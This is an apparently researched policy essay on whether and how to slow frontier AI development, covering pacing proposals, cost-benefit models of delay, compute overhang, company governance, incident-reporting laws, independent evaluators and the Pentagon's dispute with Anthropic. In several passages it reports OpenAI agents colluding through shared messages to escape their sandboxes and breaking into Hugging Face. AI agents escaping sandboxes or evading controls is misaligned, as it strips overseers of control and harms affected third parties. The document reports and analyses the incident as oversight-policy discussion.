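Small steps can also prepare for larger ones. Lifland thinks it is useful for Anthropic to practice keeping a new model out of its research, and a company that has learned to do this for 14 days will find it easier to do it for 90. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may matter more than either delay, because extra time reduces the risk only if someone uses it well.

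Still, the proposals fall short of Amodei's goal. He wants an extra year or two, but the 60-day wait he recommends writing into law would provide only about four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the fifth principle could add more time, but neither is automatic. In the invented example above, even a nine-month wait delays the fifth model by less than nine months.

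The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down on its own. Amodei writes that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project put the lead at about four to eight months in July, but thought China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it could no longer copy their newest work. The United States might therefore be able to slow down for a year without losing its lead, but probably not for two. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

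Amodei rejected that order of events in a post on X on December 6, saying that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low," but added that "we should try," according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A week earlier he had written that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, so he now seems more open to one if everyone takes part. He also said that a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two, the amount of time he had hoped in September to gain from pacing.

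He considers a global slowdown more realistic than a pause. Democracies would adopt safety rules at home and use security measures and export controls to hold China back, while the Chinese Communist Party would limit its own AI because it saw AI as a threat to its power. This would not require a treaty, but it would work only if China's leaders feared advanced AI more than falling further behind.

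## The case for continuing, and what a delay costs and buys

Slowing AI development would also postpone the good that more capable AI could do. People who want development to continue think this loss is large and that a delay would add little safety. Some also expect a delay to leave fewer people in control of AI, or to make the next advance more dangerous.

### Lives and income lost while people wait

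The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today could expect to live longer if someone built it fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures for both. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die from surgery but might also die while putting it off.

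On this view, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day waiting period Amodei wants in law would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If a superintelligence could prevent every death, about 21 million people would die because of that delay. If it could prevent one death in ten, the number would be about two million. Clinical trials would make the cures arrive later, but they would not reduce the deaths caused by the delay, because the delay would push back the trials too.

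If advanced AI would eventually raise world output by 10 percent, each year of delay would also cost a tenth of a year's output, or more than $10 trillion. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to lose from waiting. Many 85-year-olds, for example, would not live through a ten-year wait for a safer system.

All these losses depend on benefits nobody has seen yet. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world," as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* This is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, but it is a reason not to treat the cures as certain.

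A slowdown would also leave existing models in use. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggest that developers could move staff and computing power from automating AI research to spreading AI through the economy, including through specialized tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some benefits might then arrive sooner. In remarks that Zvi reproduces, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Most people would lose nothing compared with what they expect from AI, but they would lose a great deal compared with an explosion of progress in 2027, if one would otherwise have happened and gone well.

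### What developers learn by building

Another reason to continue is that once AGI exists, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with safety research. Until then, they can only study weaker models and hope that the lessons carry over. Bostrom expects access to AGI to bring very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about a year, until the easier problems run out. He therefore favors moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Amodei gave a similar reason for having seen little point in a slowdown in 2023.

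There is some evidence that better models speed up safety research. In an experiment that Fist and Khan describe, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas for solving an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is impressive, but it comes from one problem on which the researchers could measure success. It is harder to measure whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. Models that are good at this work can also speed up capabilities research, so the danger may grow as fast as the ability to reduce it.

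The Hugging Face incident partly supports the learning argument. OpenAI's agents exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared ways to escape their sandboxes, and researchers probably could not have learned that they would do this without running them. But OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this behavior in May, and the company continued until July without understanding it. A company learns little from building a system if it does not stop long enough to study what happened. Supporters of a moratorium also make an exception for superintelligence, because people might not survive the mistakes they would need to learn from.

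### How serious the danger is

David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has argued for years that people exaggerate the danger. In August 2025 he said, "Doomer narratives were wrong." According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main reason was that five major American companies were competing closely, so no single model or company had taken over. He has since called AI "the new climate change," an imminent catastrophe that seems to require government intervention but has "very little evidence to support it." In the same remarks, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said he was open to evidence and conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model was on the level of a cyber weapon.

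Sacks has been largely right about competition. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in blind tests of website coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But competition between companies does not show that any of them can control its models. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less serious. These events are strong evidence that control sometimes fails, but because they did limited damage, they are much weaker evidence that a failure would be catastrophic.

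Zvi lists three basic objections to a pause: that companies and countries could never coordinate one, that AI's potential is too great to give up, and that AI has too little potential to need one. The last two are hard to combine. If AI will soon be powerful enough to defeat aging, it will probably be powerful enough to do great harm, and if it will not, people would lose much less from a delay. Someone can still believe both that AI will transform medicine and that people will control it easily, but they need separate evidence for that.

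### Open models and smaller firms

Sacks also argues that safety rules would protect the largest developers from competition. In July 2026 he objected to labeling open Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft. American companies can download these models and run them without sending data to China. He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two US start-ups that built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that discouraging this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

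A month later Sacks warned that an industry body for setting AI standards would be a "Trojan horse," because its voluntary tests could become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, added that heavy restrictions could drive investment out of the United States (both reported in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Palihapitiya described it as a case for stopping open source and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic," as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the argument more positively, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a few companies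 and governments controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Whether a delay would harm smaller firms depends on its design. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than a company's earlier ones would barely affect a start-up that adapts Kimi K2.5, and slower progress at the frontier could give the start-up time to catch up. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which would badly hurt developers of open models. Amodei replied to his critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while favoring smaller ones, and that many rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low training costs. Companies with many lawyers would still find a long approval process easier to handle.

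Continuing at full speed could also concentrate power. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Fist and Khan point out that if progress accelerates, the same few months would leave the public much further behind. A company with private use of a far better model could gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or business, and open models released months later would not remove it.

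Sacks's argument counts mainly against compulsory delays, because he does not object to voluntary ones. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told both companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished, but without an exemption from antitrust law or a government approval process.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe without a delay, and *p*₁ the probability with one. Let *V* be the value of a good outcome without a delay, with a catastrophe counting as zero. Suppose the delay lasts *T* years and each year reduces the value of a good outcome by *c*.

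Without the delay, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*₀)*V*. With the delay, it is (1 − *p*₁)(*V* − *cT*). The second is larger when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*V* > (1 − *p*₁)*cT*.

The left side is the value of reducing the risk by delaying. The right side is the value lost by waiting, multiplied by the chance of a good outcome, because a catastrophe would destroy the postponed benefits anyway.

Suppose a one-year delay reduces the risk from 10 to 9 percent but loses 1 percent of *V*. The expected gain from the lower risk is 1 percent of *V*. The expected loss is 0.91 percent, because the delay loses value only if the catastrophe is avoided, which has a 91 percent chance. The delay is therefore just worth having. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the expected gain and loss as percentages of *V*.

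| Assumptions | Risk removed | Cost of waiting | Is the delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 10% to 9% in one year, at a cost of 1% | 1.00 | 0.91 | Yes, barely |
| Risk falls to 5% instead | 5.00 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Risk falls only to 9.9% | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Risk falls from 50% to 49% | 1.00 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Risk falls from 2% to 1.8% | 0.20 | 0.98 | No |
| The same reduction takes two years | 1.00 | 1.82 | No |
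| Each year costs 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Each year costs 2.4% | 1.00 | 2.18 | No |

As a rule of thumb, when the risk is fairly low, a delay is worth it if the percentage points of risk it removes each year exceed the percentage of *V* that is lost each year. The likelihood of a catastrophe matters mostly because a large risk leaves more to remove. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should still oppose a delay that does nothing to reduce it.

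### How much a year of waiting costs

Bostrom makes it possible to estimate *c*. His main calculations count only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. So in this model, building a superintelligence immediately is better than never building one unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

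The choice is less extreme if people can wait for safety to improve. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives optimal waiting times, some of which appear below. Progress of 10 percent a year means each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Safety progress per year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
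| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and each year of safety work removes only a modest part of it. If the work goes very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting for it is usually of little use.

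These results depend on a large expected loss from waiting. In the model, everyone has a one in 40 chance of dying each year. Each death loses 1,400 years of life, so a year's delay loses an average of 35 years per person. People live one ordinary year in the meantime, so the net loss is 34 years out of 1,400, or 2.4 percent of *V*. With a loss that large, the delay in the first example is not worthwhile.

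But one in 40 is much too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly one in 130. At that rate, a year's delay loses about 0.7 percent of *V*, and the delay in the example is worthwhile after all. The yearly loss would rise during a long wait as today's young people grew old, so the higher figure is more reasonable for a delay of decades. For the delays of a few months or years that most supporters of pacing want, even someone who cares only about people alive today should use a figure closer to 0.7 percent.

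People who also care about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving those generations out, a surprising choice given that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the huge number of people who might live in the distant future. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a year's delay might lose only about a millionth of *V*, and almost any reduction in risk would justify it. Bostrom says he has left this perspective for later work and that his results do not by themselves support any policy, but Häggström thinks readers may treat them as advice anyway.

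Other dangers set a minimum for the expected loss from delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, and a superintelligence would remove them, each year of waiting would carry an expected loss of at least 0.1 percent of *V*. Binder (2021) modeled this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is worrying because executives who hope to live for centuries could choose a bigger gamble than is best for humanity.

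Some moral objections apply whatever the value of *c*. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the share of people who die, so under the simple model it would also be worth killing 97 percent of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years, which few people would accept. He also tests a version in which people value extra years less when they already expect many. With a 20 percent starting risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, this changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. Häggström doubts that such adjustments come close to what most people want, and thinks nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That is a reasonable demand for a decision that could kill everyone, though it would allow a majority who are healthy to make those who are dying wait.

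### What extra time would buy

The other important quantity is how much risk a delay removes. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, gives about a 40 percent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse. Thomas calls the number very approximate and says it changes from day to day. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Thomas lists what slower development would leave time for:

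- much better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- a well-funded group of independent auditors with plenty of practice at inspecting AI companies
- using AI to automate alignment research
- stronger ways to control models that might not be aligned
- detailed investigations, including by outsiders, of individual cases of misbehavior
- better defenses against biological threats

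If a year of this work removed a tenth of a 40 percent risk, it would be worth 4 percent of *V*, which would justify the delay even if delay loses 2.4 percent a year. If the starting risk were 1 percent, removing a tenth of it would be worth only 0.1 percent, and someone who counts only existing people should favor continuing. The list shows that researchers have useful work to do, but nobody has measured how much risk that work would remove, which may be the most important number in the debate.

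Oversight appears to be falling behind. According to Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi also quotes, METR could no longer measure how well the best models work on their own once tasks exceeded about 13 hours of human work. Defenders also had little time to prepare before open models matched Mythos's hacking skills. This makes it more plausible that a delay would help, because it would give the people who test models time to catch up. But the delay would have to be long enough for them to develop tests that work, which would take more than a few weeks.

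OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training is a small example of what a delay can achieve. Kahn reports that the company added more thorough monitoring of its models' written reasoning during training and testing, made its sandboxes harder to escape, and began checking the models' actions more closely. These are useful fixes for specific weaknesses that OpenAI had just discovered. It is much less clear how many such fixes it would take to make a superintelligence safe, or whether two weeks of work on that problem would achieve anything.

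A delay could even increase the risk. Bostrom notes that development could move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries, or military programs with less democratic oversight. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when it mattered more. If the risk rose, *p*₁ in the formula would be higher than *p*₀, and a delay would not be worth it even if waiting had no other downside. The people who care most about future generations therefore have the most reason to examine whether a delay would make AI safer.

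### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause could also backfire if chips and algorithms kept improving while companies waited. When the pause ended, developers could train a far more powerful model than the last one they had studied. Bostrom calls the unused capacity an overhang. He adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from and adapt to the models in between. In the extreme case, hardware would improve until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could enforce the pause.

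The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, developers would have about 12 percent more after a 60-day wait, twice as much after one year, and 32 times as much after five years. The objection is therefore weak against the waiting periods in Amodei's plan but serious against a halt of many years.

A sudden jump after the pause could also reverse the result. Suppose safety work during a one-year pause would reduce the risk from 10 to 8 percent, but the jump would add 1.5 points. The pause would then reduce the risk by only half a point, which is worth 0.5 percent of *V*. If a year's delay loses 1 percent of *V*, the pause would no longer be worthwhile.

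Supporters of a long pause can reply that it need not let chips and better algorithms accumulate. Sanders's data center bill would stop the construction of new AI data centers, and MIRI's treaty would monitor chips and restrict research on better algorithms. These measures would reduce the jump, but they would also make waiting more harmful, because the same data centers run AI for hospitals, scientists and businesses. Palihapitiya warns that restrictions would drive away investment. If he is right, the overhang objection is somewhat weaker, since companies that expect a long pause would buy fewer chips. But if the investment moved abroad, the chips would accumulate there.

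Customers could use some of the computing power during a pause. In October 2026 the investor Ben Horowitz said on the *All-In* podcast that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2028, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Few chips would sit idle if demand stayed that strong. But serving customers would not remove the overhang, because companies could switch many of the chips back to training as soon as the pause ended.

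A better answer is to end the pause in stages. A government could, for example, let developers double the computing power in their largest training run every six months, provided that the previous model had passed its safety tests. After a five-year pause, they would need five doublings, or two and a half years, to reach the 32-fold increase. They could study each model along the way, and the extra chips would not cause a sudden jump unless someone broke the limit. The government would have to keep enforcing that limit after the pause officially ended, when companies would have the chips to train a much larger model and a strong reason to do it before their competitors.

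## Whether companies or public authorities should decide

Ending a pause in stages would require someone with the power to hold back companies that had the chips and a motive to go faster. Developers currently settle most such questions themselves. Some people would leave the choice with them, because they know their models best and can act within hours. Others want independent auditors, backed by law, to check the developers' work. Still others think elected governments should give the orders, because voters did not choose the executives of OpenAI or Google.

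### What directors owe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware companies, so their directors owe care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. This duty leaves directors a lot of room to pause, though people often think it forbids a pause by requiring them to seek the highest profit. Courts rarely overrule directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest, and a board could easily argue that a disaster would ruin the company. The duty becomes an obstacle mainly when directors openly sacrifice shareholders' interests for someone else's benefit.

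A public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, removes most of that obstacle. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's main business has had the same legal form since 2025.

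The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a delay would lose a company $5 billion and make a serious cyberattack on hospitals slightly less likely. Directors could lawfully choose the delay, or consider the hospitals and go ahead anyway. The hospitals could not sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this corporate form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it.

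A developer must also keep its promises to its customers. A bank that relies on a model to detect fraud may suffer badly if the developer withdraws it overnight, so a well-drafted contract specifies when the developer may suspend service. People outside the contract usually have no say in those terms, even if they bear the risk.

### What a developer must report, and how soon

Developers must promptly report serious accidents to governments. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires a report without undue delay, and a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds specific deadlines.

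| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's ordinary deadline is very long for an emergency. OpenAI's agents caused an outage on July 4, and 17 days later the company told the public that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face a week after the main intrusion had ended, so even a two-day deadline might not have brought an earlier warning.

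How a law defines a critical incident matters as much as its deadlines. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which helps explain how a state official could testify that the break-in did not meet the threshold. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did, but it also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law written around injuries will often fail to cover an accident that does little damage, even though such an accident can be the best warning of a worse one.

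### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to protect its purpose from its investors. It gave one special share to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It is also giving one to a company that its seven founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of stock:

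| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% on almost everything, including the directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

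If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among class A votes. It lapses once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days. Until then, outside investors cannot vote Anthropic's leaders out for slowing down, so those leaders could hardly claim that shareholders had forced them to race.

The trust is a weaker check on the founders than its board majority suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which it calls a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are a health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may still be good at asking hard questions, but in an emergency they would depend on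 Anthropic's staff for the technical answers.

Vacancies can also cancel the trust's majority. Before the share sale, the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive, who could break ties. He could have won a vote against all of the trust's directors if the other two had sided with him. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

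Investors and suppliers can also put pressure on a company without voting. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to meet them. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A short delay would barely affect these arrangements, but a halt of a year or more could put them in serious doubt.

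### How self-restraint has held up

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against public benefit could lead some investors to value its shares less. But when Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, its shares rose roughly 7 percent at the opening of trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

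This is only weak evidence against the idea that markets always punish caution. Investors may have liked the tighter security, or expected Amodei's proposed rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend. Above all, the delay was short and Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it tested investors' patience far less than a halt that cut revenue for a year would.

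Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed its training run anyway, going further than it had led investors to expect. But the company chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether its progress by January is good enough.

Written promises have been less durable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast," like Ulysses among the sirens. Ulysses' crew had orders to ignore him if he changed his mind, but Anthropic was free to change its own policy. In February 2026 it replaced the pledge with a policy under which it would delay dangerous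 development only while it had a significant lead.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

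There is a sensible reason for a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from the rival's model, a company that keeps its own strict filter may lose customers and protect hardly anyone. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds a danger of its own. Also, if one careless developer drops a safeguard, a second may relax its own rules a little, and a third can then cite both rivals to justify doing the same. Each company would decide for itself whether the clause's conditions were met, when it had the most to gain from finding that they were.

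Employees can object when a company lowers its standards. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A resignation can alert the public and deprive a company of a skilled employee, but it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. It also means the company loses someone who might have argued against the next one.

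The dispute at OpenAI was harsher. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

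The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer has good reason to guard sensitive information, especially if thieves could use it to steal a model, and the researchers could have broken a reasonable rule even if they were sincere. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and the dispute was partly about how its staff should talk to an outside group that assesses OpenAI. California's law may not have helped, because it protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but does not list private evaluators.

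### Auditors with the law behind them

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the public should not leave the pace of AI to Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere about the danger but points out that he was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that hindered it. Karpf would rather see existing authorities act. He cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, who has argued that the agency could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively.

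Amodei has asked for binding law. Earlier in 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. His November principles went further. The dispute is therefore more about who shapes the law than whether to have one.

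Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya have made that kind of accusation because they fear the rules would be too hard on everyone else, while Karpf fears they would be too easy on Anthropic. Both could be right about a rule requiring companies to do what Anthropic already does, since complying would cost Anthropic almost nothing but could cost its competitors a lot.

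The charge fits some of the proposals better than others, depending on what each would make Anthropic change. A law requiring embedded evaluators would mostly affect other companies, because Anthropic had already agreed to admit them. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would demand a much bigger change from Anthropic, which now waits only 14. A government power to block models would also expose it to a serious loss. Even a rule that helps the company behind it can be a good rule. Congress should still be wary, because Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative plans and will probably have more technical experts than the committees that review them.

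Karpf's doubts about the evaluators are harder to dismiss. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits among its employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the company instead pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on it for their income. Karpf also quotes SE Gyges, a critic who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few people, and has only such authority over Anthropic as Anthropic could take away. The last point applies to any voluntary arrangement, including the one under which METR and Redwood Research looked into the Hugging Face incident.

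Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to, and thinks Anthropic's plan looks more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. But federal law already required Enron to have independent auditors. The problem was that Enron chose Andersen, paid it and also bought consulting from it. A law that makes every AI developer hire an evaluator could fail in the same way, especially if developers can choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

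A better law would let a public agency assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers. It would forbid developers from ending the evaluators' access, let evaluators take urgent findings straight to the agency, and make them wait a year or two before working for a company they had assessed. The law would not fix the shortage of qualified people, and a long waiting period might make it worse. It would, however, deal with Gyges's complaint about authority, because the developer could no longer dismiss the evaluators.

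### The Pentagon's demands

There is a strong democratic argument for putting the state in charge. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a government can make every developer follow the same order. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested this argument, but in that case the government wanted the company to lift restrictions rather than add them.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its limits on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic did not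 think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the potential consequences of a mistake. It also believed that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.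 The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3, the first for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

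### Two rulings that both stand

The government had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so each court reviewed a different decision. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had backed away from the central claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The judge also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract right after the designation and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

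On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

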